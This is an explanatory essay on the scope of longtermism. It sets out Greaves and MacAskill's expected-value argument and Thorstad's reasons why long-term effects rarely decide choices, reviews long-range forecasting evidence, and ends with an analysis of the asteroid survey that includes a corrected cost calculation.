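# Which Causes Qualify as Longtermist? Exogenous Risk, Regular Occurrence and Tractable Solutions as Limits on Longtermism

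## What longtermism claims and how critics propose to limit it

Longtermism is the view that in a large class of decisions the best option is the one that is best, or nearly best, for the far future. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, and it caught on within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out where money and effort do the most good. The idea is older. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed the value of the lives that human extinction would prevent. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, implies that humanity should maximise its chance of settling space. A decade later Nick Beckstead reached a similar conclusion about humanity's long-term trajectory from a broader set of assumptions.

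The problems longtermists work on, which they call causes, include detecting asteroids, preventing engineered pandemics and reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some critics find the case for asteroid detection plausible, but the case for most of the others much less so. Asteroids come from outside human affairs, astronomers can estimate how often large ones strike, and people can find them early, then deflect them or prepare for the impact. It is far from obvious that AI risk shares these features. The dispute is over whether longtermism can justify work on any cause that lacks them.

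### The argument from future lives

The standard case for longtermism uses expected value, the average of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain. The case also relies heavily on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible outcome about as bad.

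The most careful version of the longtermist argument comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. Humanity has some 5,000 years of recorded history. It has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives by multiplying the length of a possible future by the number of lives it could hold per century. Ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries makes 10¹⁴ lives. A civilisation that spread through the Solar System might hold 10¹⁹ lives per century for 10⁸ centuries, or 10²⁷ lives, and one that filled the Milky Way might reach 10³⁶. If digital minds are possible and count morally, the Milky Way figure rises to 10⁴⁵.

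Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, if any. But the expected number of future lives is an average weighted by probability, and the largest possibilities dominate it. An even chance that no future people will exist only halves the expected number, while a credence of 0.01% that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, which they use as their main estimate. They concede that a reader may not want the argument to depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also use two much lower figures.

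Greaves and MacAskill compare these numbers with a benchmark for the good that money can do in the near term. Insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper bound, though they admit that more speculative programmes might do better. They leave aside work on factory farming, because including it would require comparing the welfare of different species, and they also leave out bednets' effects on the far future. They think even a much higher benchmark would hardly affect the argument.

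If bednets were equally cost-effective at any scale, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, $1 billion spent on them would save 250,000 people. The last column below shows how much $1 billion would have to reduce extinction risk to do as much good as bednets, which is 250,000 divided by each estimate of future lives.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | What it corresponds to | Cut in extinction risk that matches $1 billion of bednets |
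|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's floor for a reasonable estimate | 1 in 4 quintillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion credence in settling the Solar System, with no digital minds and no wider settlement | 1 in 4 trillion |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with no credence in anything larger | 1 in 400 million |

On the main estimate, almost any real reduction in risk does more good than spending the same money on bednets. The restricted estimate leaves much more room for dispute. Supporters of a project have to show that it would reduce risk by at least one part in 400 million with a billion dollars, and for most hazards nobody has measurements that precise.

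These calculations assume that value is total welfare, that future lives will be good on average, and that risky options should be ranked by expected value. Greaves and MacAskill argue that most such assumptions can be relaxed without weakening their case much, but they concede that the case may depend on the orthodox treatment of very small probabilities.

### Two versions of the thesis

Greaves and MacAskill defend axiological strong longtermism. The thesis is axiological because it concerns how good the options are. Whether anyone has a duty to take the best one is a separate, deontic question, which they take up later in the paper. The thesis makes two claims about "the most important decision situations facing agents today". First, an option can be near-best overall only if it is also near-best for the far future. Second, any option that is near-best overall has far-future benefits many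 times larger than its near-term ones. They count the far future as starting about a century from now, and they measure benefits ex ante, by what people can reasonably expect when they decide.

In this thesis, the most important decisions are a society choosing how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual making the same choice, and an individual choosing a career. The thesis can be true even if it fails for all other decisions. To support it, it is enough to find a single option open to society whose expected far-future benefits greatly exceed those of bednets, without showing that most attempts to help the far future succeed.

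The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, targets an older and wider formulation that Greaves and MacAskill used in a 2019 draft. In that version, strong longtermism holds in a decision whenever the best option, judged ex ante, belongs to a fairly small set of options whose effects on the very long-run future are best. The formulation isn't restricted to important decisions, so one can ask whether the thesis holds for any choice, including a choice of breakfast cereal. The scope of longtermism is the set of decisions in which the thesis is true, and Thorstad asks how large that set is.

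Opinions differ widely on the scope of longtermism. In a talk on the paper, Thorstad described opponents who think it applies to few or no decisions, even in philanthropy, where longtermists are most comfortable. Beckstead, by contrast, has extended it to decisions about global health, and Owen Cotton-Barratt to the choice of a topic at the dinner table. Thorstad himself thinks it applies to far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose, though probably to some.

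### Swamping options

Longtermism could be true and still change little about what we should do. Perhaps economic growth is the best thing for people now and also close to the best thing for people in a thousand years. A government that pursued growth for ordinary reasons would then already be choosing a near-best option for the far future. To set such cases aside, Thorstad focuses on what he calls swamping options.

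A swamping option is one whose expected long-term benefit exceeds, in size, the expected short-term effect of every available option. Write ΔL_o for the long-term value that option o adds relative to some baseline, such as doing nothing, and ΔS_o for the short-term value it adds. Then o is a swamping option when

E[ΔL_o] > max |E[ΔS_o']|

where E stands for expected value and the maximum runs over all the options o' that the person could take. The vertical bars strip off the sign, so that a large short-term harm raises the bar just as a large short-term benefit does.

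An option is a swamping option only if its long-term effects are larger than the short-term effects of every available option, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a donor has $1 million, and the option with the largest short-term effect is bednets, which would save 250 lives. A research project that would save two lives soon and 200 in the far future does nearly all its good in the long term, but it is not a swamping option because 200 is less than 250. It would be one if it saved 300 lives in the far future.

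Swamping longtermism holds in a decision when the best option is a swamping option and is also near-best for the far future. Thorstad suggests that "near-best" could mean having at least 90% of the highest expected long-term benefit available. This is the form of the view that would change what people do, since it implies that the short-term option they thought best often isn't. Longtermists also rely mostly on it when they move from value to duty, because an obligation to help the far future can plausibly override other obligations only if the stakes are very much larger.

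Thorstad thinks swamping options are scarce because the probability of a large lasting effect often falls quickly as the size of the effect increases, possible long-run benefits and harms tend to cancel out, and people are unaware of many of the best options.

### Which decisions, and which causes

Knowing in which decisions longtermism is true does not settle which causes deserve money on longtermist grounds, though the two questions are easily confused.

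If asteroid detection were the only longtermist cause worth funding and could always absorb more money, every donor free to give to anything would have a swamping option. Longtermism would then hold for all of those donors' decisions, even though every other longtermist cause was a waste of money. With the same list of worthwhile causes, longtermism may well be false of the decision facing a health ministry that must spend a fixed budget on malaria, because asteroid detection is not among its options.

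Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, tie the valuable longtermist opportunities to people in particular positions: philanthropists with no constraints on what they support, talented people choosing a career, and policymakers who can direct public funds or write regulations. Thorstad's view of which decisions qualify has changed somewhat. In an earlier version of *The scope of longtermism*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, Thorstad allowed that swamping longtermism may be true of present-day philanthropy that is open to any cause. In the later version, the example favourable to longtermism is a narrower decision, whether the United States Congress should fund a survey of dangerous asteroids in the early 1990s. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument calls such favourable cases "rare exceptions".

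Readers can mistake a claim about rare decisions for a claim about causes, and critics of longtermism often have causes in mind. They ask whether the reasoning that works for asteroids also works for AI. This is a fair question, but answering it requires explaining what makes asteroids different.

### Where the three criteria come from

Thorstad grants that Congress's decision may have been a real case of swamping longtermism, but calls such cases "quite special". The wording of the three criteria comes from an argument over that concession. On 21 May 2025 Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad. One commenter replied that Greaves and MacAskill had answered him in advance, because their argument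 relied on asteroid monitoring and Thorstad had not faulted it on that example.

On 25 May a commenter with the username David T (not Thorstad, whom the comment mentions in the third person) denied that longtermism is in practice limited to "exogenous risks with predictable regularity and identifiable and sustainable solutions". David T argued that longtermists back a much wider range of projects, so Thorstad's criticisms apply to at least some of what they do.

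The phrase began as a description of the asteroid case, in a sentence denying that longtermists work only on such cases. David T used "scope" loosely to mean the range of things longtermists work on, and another commenter in Mathers's thread soon pointed out that both papers use it for a set of decisions. That correction doesn't affect the description, which picks out three features of the asteroid hazard, called exogenous risk, regular occurrence and tractable solution for short.

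A risk is exogenous if its source does not depend on or respond to what people do. David T wrote in a later footnote that nobody has to worry about asteroids "becoming sneaky in response to us monitoring them". A hazard occurs regularly if scientists can estimate its rate of recurrence from a record or from physical theory, even if it does not arrive on schedule. David T did not say what "sustainable" was meant to add to the requirement for a solution. The nearest point in Thorstad is that Congress already knew of feasible ways to get the desired result at a reasonable cost. A tractable solution is therefore a known and feasible measure that predictably lowers the risk at an acceptable cost.

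The first two features predate the Forum thread. *Global catastrophic risk*, a general reference article, divides large hazards into those that humans cause and those that they do not. *Natural existential risk*, a topic page for the effective altruism community, notes that the historical record gives a fairly good sense of how often natural hazards occur. In December 2025 a writer on the Forum used the distinction more critically and proposed separating acts of nature, such as asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics, from acts of humankind, such as nuclear war and bioterrorism. The writer argued that an adversary, unlike nature, adapts to human defences, so rigorous estimates of cost-effectiveness may be impossible for acts of humankind.

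Even that proposal did not set a test for which causes qualify as longtermist. The same writer held that humanity should still try its best to prevent nuclear war and bioterrorism, and that the uncertainty was no argument against doing a lot about them. David T was describing an example, so anyone who uses its three features as criteria, and says that a cause without them fails on longtermist grounds, needs a separate argument. An asteroid has all three features, so the example cannot show which matters most or whether a cause could qualify without one of them.

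The asteroid case also depends on extinction being permanent, which the list omits. Earthquakes have all three features on the list. They are largely exogenous, they recur at rates geologists can estimate, and better building codes reliably save lives. Yet preventing deaths in an ordinary earthquake may make no foreseeable difference to how the world goes a thousand years later.

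## Three reasons why long-term effects may not decide a choice

Thorstad's three reasons for thinking that swamping options are scarce date from a June 2021 working paper. He calls them "scope-limiting factors" and names them rapid diminution (of the probability of large effects), washing out (of gains against harms) and option unawareness. He thinks they are present in most, but not all, human decisions, and he accepts that longtermism might still hold in a decision that has all three.

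### Rapid diminution

Any action has many possible long-term effects, and the larger ones are usually less probable. The action's expected value depends on how fast the probability falls as the effect grows. Suppose an action has a one-in-ten chance of saving 10 lives in the far future, which adds one life to its expected value. If each tenfold increase in the benefit makes it only five times less likely, a benefit of 100 lives adds two lives, a benefit of 1,000 adds four, and the contributions keep doubling. But if each tenfold increase makes the benefit 100 times less likely, the contributions are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total stays below 1.12 lives no matter how many larger benefits are included.

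Thorstad illustrates the faster fall with a normal distribution, or bell curve. If an action's long-term effect centres on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance that it does more good than saving 50 lives is less than one in a million. The chance of an astronomical benefit is too small to affect the expected value. In Thorstad's talk, the curve centres on ten lives saved, with a standard deviation of 20. Benefits greater than 210 lives saved, which is ten standard deviations above the centre, add almost nothing to the expected value.

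Using a bell curve already assumes that large lasting effects are rare, because its tails are thin. Thorstad does not think it is always the right model, so he needs evidence that real actions rarely have such effects. He looks for it in persistence studies, in which economists and other social scientists trace the effects of historical events to the present.

Some of the field's most surprising results are about effects that did not last. American bombing devastated parts of Japan in the Second World War and parts of Vietnam a generation later. Half a century on, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad's point is that the local damage did not persist as one would have guessed. He adds that the atomic bombings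 may still have had enormous long-term effects, because they ended a war.

There are apparent exceptions. Economists have argued that the plough changed norms about fertility and increased the division of labour between men and women, and that the African slave trade lowered trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest. Others credit the Catholic Church with spreading the psychological traits that now distinguish Western populations. Thorstad replies that these findings are few and that critics have proposed other explanations for many of them. He also points out that most of the causes had short-term effects of comparable importance. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so even if it also lowered trust for centuries, its long-term effects would not clearly swamp its short-term ones.

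The economist Philip Trammell questions how much the evidence on bombing proves, because a city can regain its old population and still have suffered a permanent loss. Suppose Hiroshima was growing steadily and the bomb set its population back ten years. The city would soon pass its pre-war size, but in every later year it would have only the population it would otherwise have had a decade earlier. At 1% growth a year, it would be about a tenth smaller than it would have been without the bomb, for as long as the growth continued.

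Trammell's objection works well against the figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which compare each city with its own past. It is weaker against the comparisons between heavily and lightly bombed areas, because a district stuck ten years behind its neighbours should be smaller or poorer than they are. But if the war set back bombed and unbombed areas alike, these comparisons would not show it.

Even a permanent delay may matter less than it seems. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses such changes in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. He pictures the value of the future as the area under a curve that plots how well things are going at each moment. He calls a shift of the whole curve to an earlier date an advancement, and a ten-year setback is the reverse. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary thread* on the book, Ord explains that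 the effect of an advancement persists, but its value does not scale with how long humanity lasts. He allows an exception for a future whose value grows exponentially until the very end, which he thinks unlikely over the very long run.

The recovery of a city is also weak evidence about the recovery of the world, because people from elsewhere can repopulate a ruined city. In another chapter that the *Summary thread* covers, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden examined what three standard models of fertility imply after a global catastrophe. If a pandemic killed many people but left buildings and machines intact, only the Malthusian model, in which births rise when there are more resources per person, unambiguously predicts that the population would recover. If a catastrophe destroyed people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models predicts a recovery. A disaster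 that killed 10% of people could then also reduce the number of future lives by 10%, which is 10¹³ lives on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Fertility may not follow any of these models, but they give some reason to think that effects persist more easily across the whole world than in a single city.

Even if researchers examined 100 historical events and found no lasting effect in any of them, the chance of a lasting effect could still be as high as 3% per event, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Longtermist calculations often rest on chances of one in a million or less, which researchers could not distinguish from zero with any list of historical cases. Persistence studies support the view that most actions have no large lasting effect, but they cannot measure the probability of the rare, large effects on which the expected value depends.

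One might also object that almost everything we do has lasting effects. A traffic delay changes when people meet and conceive children, and therefore who will exist in every later generation. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that changing who exists need not change how good the future is. He also concedes that some actions have a real chance of changing the value of the future by far more than their short-term effects. Rapid diminution does not apply to those actions, so he relies on washing out instead.

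### Washing out

Thorstad says that an action's long-term effects wash out when their probability distribution is highly symmetric about zero. For example, a person driving to work might crash into someone who would otherwise have founded a world government, but they might equally crash into that founder's chief opponent. Both possibilities have enormous stakes, but they largely cancel on average because their effects point in opposite directions.

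Even partial cancellation can greatly reduce an action's expected benefit. If an action has a 30% chance of saving 1,000 lives in the far future and a 29% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, its expected benefit is ten lives, compared with 300 if one ignored the harm. The argument is weaker when the stakes are astronomical. With 10¹⁴ lives in place of 1,000, the same one-point gap leaves an expected benefit of 10¹² lives, so washing out has to be nearly complete to matter, unless rapid diminution has already reduced the stakes. In the talk, Thorstad says that neither argument is enough without the other.

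Thorstad's argument for expecting so much symmetry starts from a common idea among Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. Someone who knows nothing about an action's long-term value has no reason to expect good rather than harm, so their prior, the distribution they hold before seeing any evidence, should be symmetric about zero. If they then get only weak evidence, their view will hardly change and will stay nearly symmetric.

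Not everyone accepts the starting point. Greaves has described cases of complex cluelessness, in which people have substantial reasons to expect an action to have good long-run effects, quite different reasons to expect bad ones, and no way to weigh them. No one knows enough in such cases to treat the two sides as balanced. Thorstad grants in a note that complete symmetry may be the wrong description of these cases. But this does little to help longtermists, because someone who can't weigh the two sides also can't say that the action is good in expectation.

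### How much to trust a noisy forecast

A forecast can have a clear direction and still deserve little weight. Thorstad makes this precise in a note, with a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Let U be the true long-term value of an action. Before any forecast, a person's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_U². They then receive a forecast F, which equals the true value plus a random error ε:

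F = U + ε

The error also follows a normal distribution, with mean zero and variance σ_ε². Suppose the forecast comes out at s. Bayes' theorem then gives a weighted average of the prior mean, which is zero, and the forecast, with each weighted by one over its variance:

E[U | F = s] = (0/σ_U² + s/σ_ε²) / (1/σ_U² + 1/σ_ε²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ_ε² turns this into

E[U | F = s] = D × s, where D = 1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²)

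D is the share of the forecast that a reasonable person should believe. It is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the spread of the prior, and it falls towards 0 as the error grows.

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 100 lives and the forecast benefit is 200 lives. If the forecast's error also has a standard deviation of 100, D is 1/2 and the person should expect a benefit of 100 lives. If the error has a standard deviation of 300, the ratio of the variances is 9, D is 1/10 and the expected benefit is 20 lives. The remaining variance is (1 − D)σ_U², so in this second case the person is still very unsure. They should give the action about a 42% chance of doing harm, down from 50% before they saw the forecast.

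Thorstad treats this shrinkage as a kind of washing out because it reflects other forecasts that people could easily have made. With slightly different evidence, people using the same method might have predicted a harm.

The formula never reduces a positive forecast to zero or below. Its result depends on the prior as much as on the error. Someone who thinks the true value could plausibly be huge in either direction has a large σ_U², so D stays close to 1 even when the forecast is poor. Thorstad can reply that rapid diminution is a reason to keep σ_U² small. The formula can't settle the dispute without an estimate of how large the errors of long-range forecasts are.

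### The record of long-range forecasting

Few people have tested forecasts over even a few decades. Kott and Perconti (2018) review the attempts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded over horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% over eleven years or more. Forecasts beyond 20 years were so rare that at least one study dropped them as outliers. Albright, by contrast, checked predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

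Old forecasts are also hard to score because, according to an analysis by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, their wording is often too vague, a problem that tends to get worse over longer horizons. Some are precise enough, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and most people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

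The most careful test at 25 years also uses slow-moving quantities. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that they had collected in 1988 and 1997, using outcomes up to 2022. Forecasters had given the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

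On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also did better than a formula that used the true frequency of change, which no one could have known at the time. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, that the probability scale was so coarse that 65% of answers were zero, and that they picked questions that would give forecasters "a sporting chance". Still, the results count against the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead.

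Longtermists need to predict what difference an action will make compared with not taking it, which is harder than forecasting what the world will be like. The evidence on short-range predictions of this kind has improved a lot. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 100 research projects and 53,298 forecasts, found that people overestimate the effects of the treatments researchers study, but that their average forecast is still quite predictive. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the results, using only experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect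 from the other papers. The models' uncertainty was also informative, since their errors were larger where they gave wider ranges.

These results cover only effects that researchers have already been able to measure. Longtermists would most like to know how fast prediction error grows with time. David Rhys Bernard, who co-wrote a chapter on far-future forecasting with Vivalt for *Essays on Longtermism*, tried to estimate this in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. He used eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poor countries. For each trial, he used a statistical method to predict the later results from the early ones, then compared the predictions with what happened, over horizons of 1 to 20 years. So that differences in difficulty between questions would not distort the estimate, he compared predictions of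 the same outcome made over different horizons.

The error grew fairly gradually, in roughly a straight line. Bernard extended the line far beyond his data and used it in the shrinkage formula. Rethink Priorities' report gives two inconsistent sets of results. Its summary says a forecast should keep 10% of its weight after 561 years and 1% after 6,168, while its introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years.

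Suppose we forecast that an action will do the same amount of good every year for a million years. If the weight on each year's benefit falls as Bernard's line implies, the million years count for about as much as 600 years at full weight on the shorter figures, or about 1,500 on the longer ones. That removes more than 99.8% of the forecast benefit. The far future would still be worth several times more than the first century, and a benefit that grew over time would lose less. Bernard warns that the results are very sensitive to his assumptions, and a line fitted to 20 years of data on cash grants is weak evidence for a claim about the next 6,000 years.

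There is hardly any track record for forecasts of a century or more. Thorstad asked a research assistant to find good reviews of forecasts at that range, and they found no credible ones outside a few narrow scientific fields. He adds that very few economists or risk analysts will attempt such forecasts, and that risk analysts who must plan for the distant future increasingly use methods without probabilities. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with some sympathy for longtermism, publishes hundreds of pages on the effects of bednets and deworming but does not estimate their effects centuries from now.

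An economist who won't predict a policy's effects 300 years from now may think it impossible, or may only think it would be bad for their career. Ilan Noy and Shakked Noy argue in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which they outline in the *Summary thread*, that academic economics rewards carefully identified causal estimates and technically difficult theory. Research on the far future has to draw on expert forecasts, historical narrative and other evidence that leading journals rarely accept. Thorstad acknowledges that what experts do may not reflect what they believe, and suggests that readers who worry about this give more weight to what forecasters say in reviews of long-term forecasting.

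Experts who do make such forecasts can still disagree widely. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chances of various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's estimates much. At least one group must be badly wrong, and it may be impossible to find out which in time to act on the answer.

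Thorstad's last reason for pessimism is that value has many parts. A forecaster can predict fairly well how many malaria deaths a bednet programme will prevent directly. But the programme may also change population size, economic growth and government spending on social services, and its overall value depends on all of these. A good record of forecasting single quantities therefore doesn't guarantee a good record of forecasting value. This worry is much smaller when one outcome, such as human extinction, matters more than everything else.

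### Option unawareness

Rapid diminution and washing out both concern single options, but one swamping option can be enough to make longtermism true of a decision. Even if such options are very rare, a person who could choose among billions of possible actions might well have one. Thorstad replies that people can only choose, in any useful sense, among options they are aware of.

He asks the reader to imagine running from masked attackers down an alley to a dead end, where you can turn left, turn right or fight. You could also break a weak pipe on the wall and spray the attackers with hot steam. You know enough physics to work this out, but it hasn't occurred to you. Many decision theorists would say that you do nothing wrong by running. They already allow for limited information about the results of each option when they judge a choice by what the person could reasonably expect. It seems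 they should also allow for limited awareness of the options themselves.

The rest of the argument depends on how many options someone has. Suppose one option in 10,000 is a swamping option. Someone who picks a dozen at random has about a 0.1% chance of including one, while someone with a million options is almost certain to. But donors read research and look for promising projects rather than compiling their lists at random, so the options they know of may be much better than average. The argument is strongest for people who choose from a short list that someone else drew up for another purpose.

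Thorstad's main example is childhood blindness. Beckstead has suggested that the long-term benefits of preventing it, for instance through a country's economic development, may exceed the benefit of sparing a child from blindness. Thorstad thinks this is false for most individual children, since few people change the distant future and those who do may change it for the worse. But there may be seventeen children whose treatment, each on a particular day, would greatly improve the course of history. Present evidence might even be enough, in principle, to identify them. A donor with $5,000 to spend on fighting childhood blindness doesn't know this plan exists and is choosing among half a dozen well-known charities. Longtermism may be true of the donor's decision if the plan counts as an option, but it is much less plausible if the plan doesn't.

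Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors who know of no good longtermist option could fund research to find one, and that the research could itself be a swamping option. Thorstad accepts this for donors who are free to support any cause, but thinks the search may cost too much for other donors. For example, a foundation that works only on deworming could in theory study millions of regions to find the one where treatment would do most for the distant future. But if ending the entire problem would cost a few billion dollars, it may be better just to treat people. The $1 million spent on a search could instead save about 250 lives through bednets, so a search with a 1% chance of success has to find an improvement worth at least 25,000 lives to break even.

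Thorstad also separates shallow unawareness, which a few hours of reading would remove, from the deeper kind in the blindness example. Research is a good answer to shallow unawareness. Whether it is a good answer to the deeper kind depends on how likely a search is to succeed and how good the options it finds would be, and he leaves readers to estimate both.

### From the factors to the three criteria

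Thorstad's argument helps explain why the three features of the asteroid case matter.

| Factor | What guards against it | Corresponding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Washing out | Good evidence about the direction and size of the effect | Exogenous risk and regular occurrence |
| Option unawareness | A measure that people already know of and can carry out | Tractable solution |
| Rapid diminution | An effect that lasts | None of the three |

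A hazard that recurs at a steady rate leaves a record that makes forecasts less noisy, which lowers σ_ε² in the shrinkage formula and raises D. Exogeneity helps to keep that record relevant. If the source of a risk doesn't react to what people do, the past rate remains a good guide after they start to defend themselves, and the defence won't provoke a new threat that cancels the benefit. Even with both features, a remedy can create dangers of its own, so washing out can return. Requiring that a solution predictably lower the risk partly addresses this problem. A known solution also deals directly with unawareness, since nobody has to search for it.

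None of the three criteria rules out rapid diminution. Earthquakes, for example, can meet all three without doing lasting damage. Rapid diminution does not apply to the Spaceguard Survey, the asteroid search that Congress funded, because survival is a state that can last a very long time.

Meeting the criteria is also only one way to avoid the factors. A record of past disasters is good evidence about a hazard, but laboratory work on how the hazard arises, or close historical parallels, might show whether an intervention is likely to help or harm. So a cause that fails a criterion may still avoid the problem that the criterion guards against. Thorstad places the burden of proof on longtermists, who must show in each case that the factors are absent or that longtermism holds in spite of them. They can try to do so with any evidence they have, including kinds that the asteroid case doesn't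 supply.

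## Asteroid detection, the case that meets all three criteria

Thorstad offers the Spaceguard Survey as a decision for which longtermists may be able to meet that burden. NASA classes any asteroid more than 1 km across as catastrophic. Besides the blast and the tsunamis, an impact of that size would change the climate much as a nuclear winter would, and crops could fail around the world. According to Thorstad, such impacts happen once every 600,000 years on average. There is mounting evidence that a much larger asteroid killed every land vertebrate weighing more than five kilograms at the end of the Cretaceous.

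In the 1990s the United States Congress funded projects to find and track asteroids and comets that come near the Earth. According to Greaves and MacAskill, by 2012 the projects had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across, and all of those over 10 km in 99% of the sky. Thorstad gives the cost as $70 million and the share of 1 km asteroids found as about 95%. None of the tracked asteroids turned out to be on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

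The survey has not yet saved anyone from a large asteroid, but the longtermist case for it depends on what Congress could reasonably expect when it decided. The survey might have found an asteroid on a collision course early enough for people to deflect it or stockpile food. Deflection and stockpiles cost money only if that happens, so most of the expected cost is in the search.

### Why the three factors are largely absent

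Thorstad thinks Congress's decision largely avoids all three scope-limiting factors. On rapid diminution, he adds that survival is less clearly a lasting benefit if other risks to humanity are high.

He gives several reasons to think the benefits do not wash out. Scientists have evidence from past impacts, and they understand what determines an impact's force well enough to build reasonably compelling computer models of the damage. Astronomy is one of the few fields with a good record of predictions over centuries, and NASA scientists were willing to estimate the chance of a catastrophic impact. Judging whether preventing extinction is good only requires deciding whether it would be good for humanity to continue.

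There may have been better options than the survey that nobody had thought of, but this option unawareness does not stop the survey from being a swamping option.

This evidence is much better on whether an asteroid will hit than on what would happen afterwards. No technological civilisation has been through an impact winter, and Thorstad notes that humans can adapt to a sudden change in climate better than dinosaurs could. Any estimate of the chance that an impact would kill everyone, or that a warning would save us, is therefore a guess. Someone could also use deflection technology as a weapon.

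### Thorstad's arithmetic

To estimate what the survey was worth, Thorstad starts with 10¹³ future lives, the lowest estimate he cites. He assumes that an undetected asteroid over 1 km across would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and he counts only impacts in the next century. He concludes that the survey cost about $7 for each future life saved.

In a footnote, he says he multiplied the number of future lives by the chance of an impact and by the chance that an impact would cause extinction. But this gives

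10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives

and $70 million divided by 1,700 lives is about $42,000 per life. The $7 figure follows only if one leaves out the chance of an impact. In that case the survey saves 10 million lives, at $7 each. The same slip is in Thorstad's 2021 working paper and in the manuscript that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted.

At $42,000 per life, the survey does about a tenth as much good per dollar as bednets, which save a life for $4,000. It would match bednets if the future held about 10¹⁴ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. It would match a charity that saves a life for $5,000 if the future held about 8 × 10¹³ lives.

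Even the corrected figure assumes that a warning would always prevent extinction. Thorstad recognises this in another note, where he says the cost would be $7,000 per life if we had only one-in-a-thousand confidence in our ability to prepare. Including the chance of an impact would raise that to $42 million. Counting only one century is conservative, however, because a catalogue of orbits would still be useful afterwards.

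The correction weakens Thorstad's favourable example, which if anything supports his view that such cases are rare. But the correction matters little to someone who expects a much larger future, because with 10¹⁸ future lives the survey would save a life for about 42 cents.

### Past and further detection

Greaves and MacAskill base their calculation on asteroids at least 10 km across. They take their assumptions from *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021), which puts the chance of such an impact at 1 in 1.5 million per century. They assume that an impact of this size would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Newberry calls the last number a placeholder, because there is little evidence on how well deflection or preparation would work.

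For further detection, the chance of an impact is much lower, 1 in 150 million over the next century, because the survey has ruled out nearly all the known candidates. Extrapolating from past spending, Newberry estimates that finding any that remain would cost $1.2 billion. The table shows these calculations alongside Thorstad's corrected one.

| | Past survey, Thorstad's assumptions | Past survey, Greaves and MacAskill | Further detection, Greaves and MacAskill |
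|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids counted | Over 1 km | Over 10 km | Over 10 km |
| Chance of an impact in a century | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million |
| Cut in extinction risk | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 300 billion |
| Cost | $70 million | $71 million | $1.2 billion |
| Lives saved per $100, main estimate | 240 million | 500 million | 300,000 |
| Lives saved per $100, low estimate | 240 | 500 | 0.3 |
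| Lives saved per $100, restricted estimate | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.00003 |
| Future lives needed to match bednets | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

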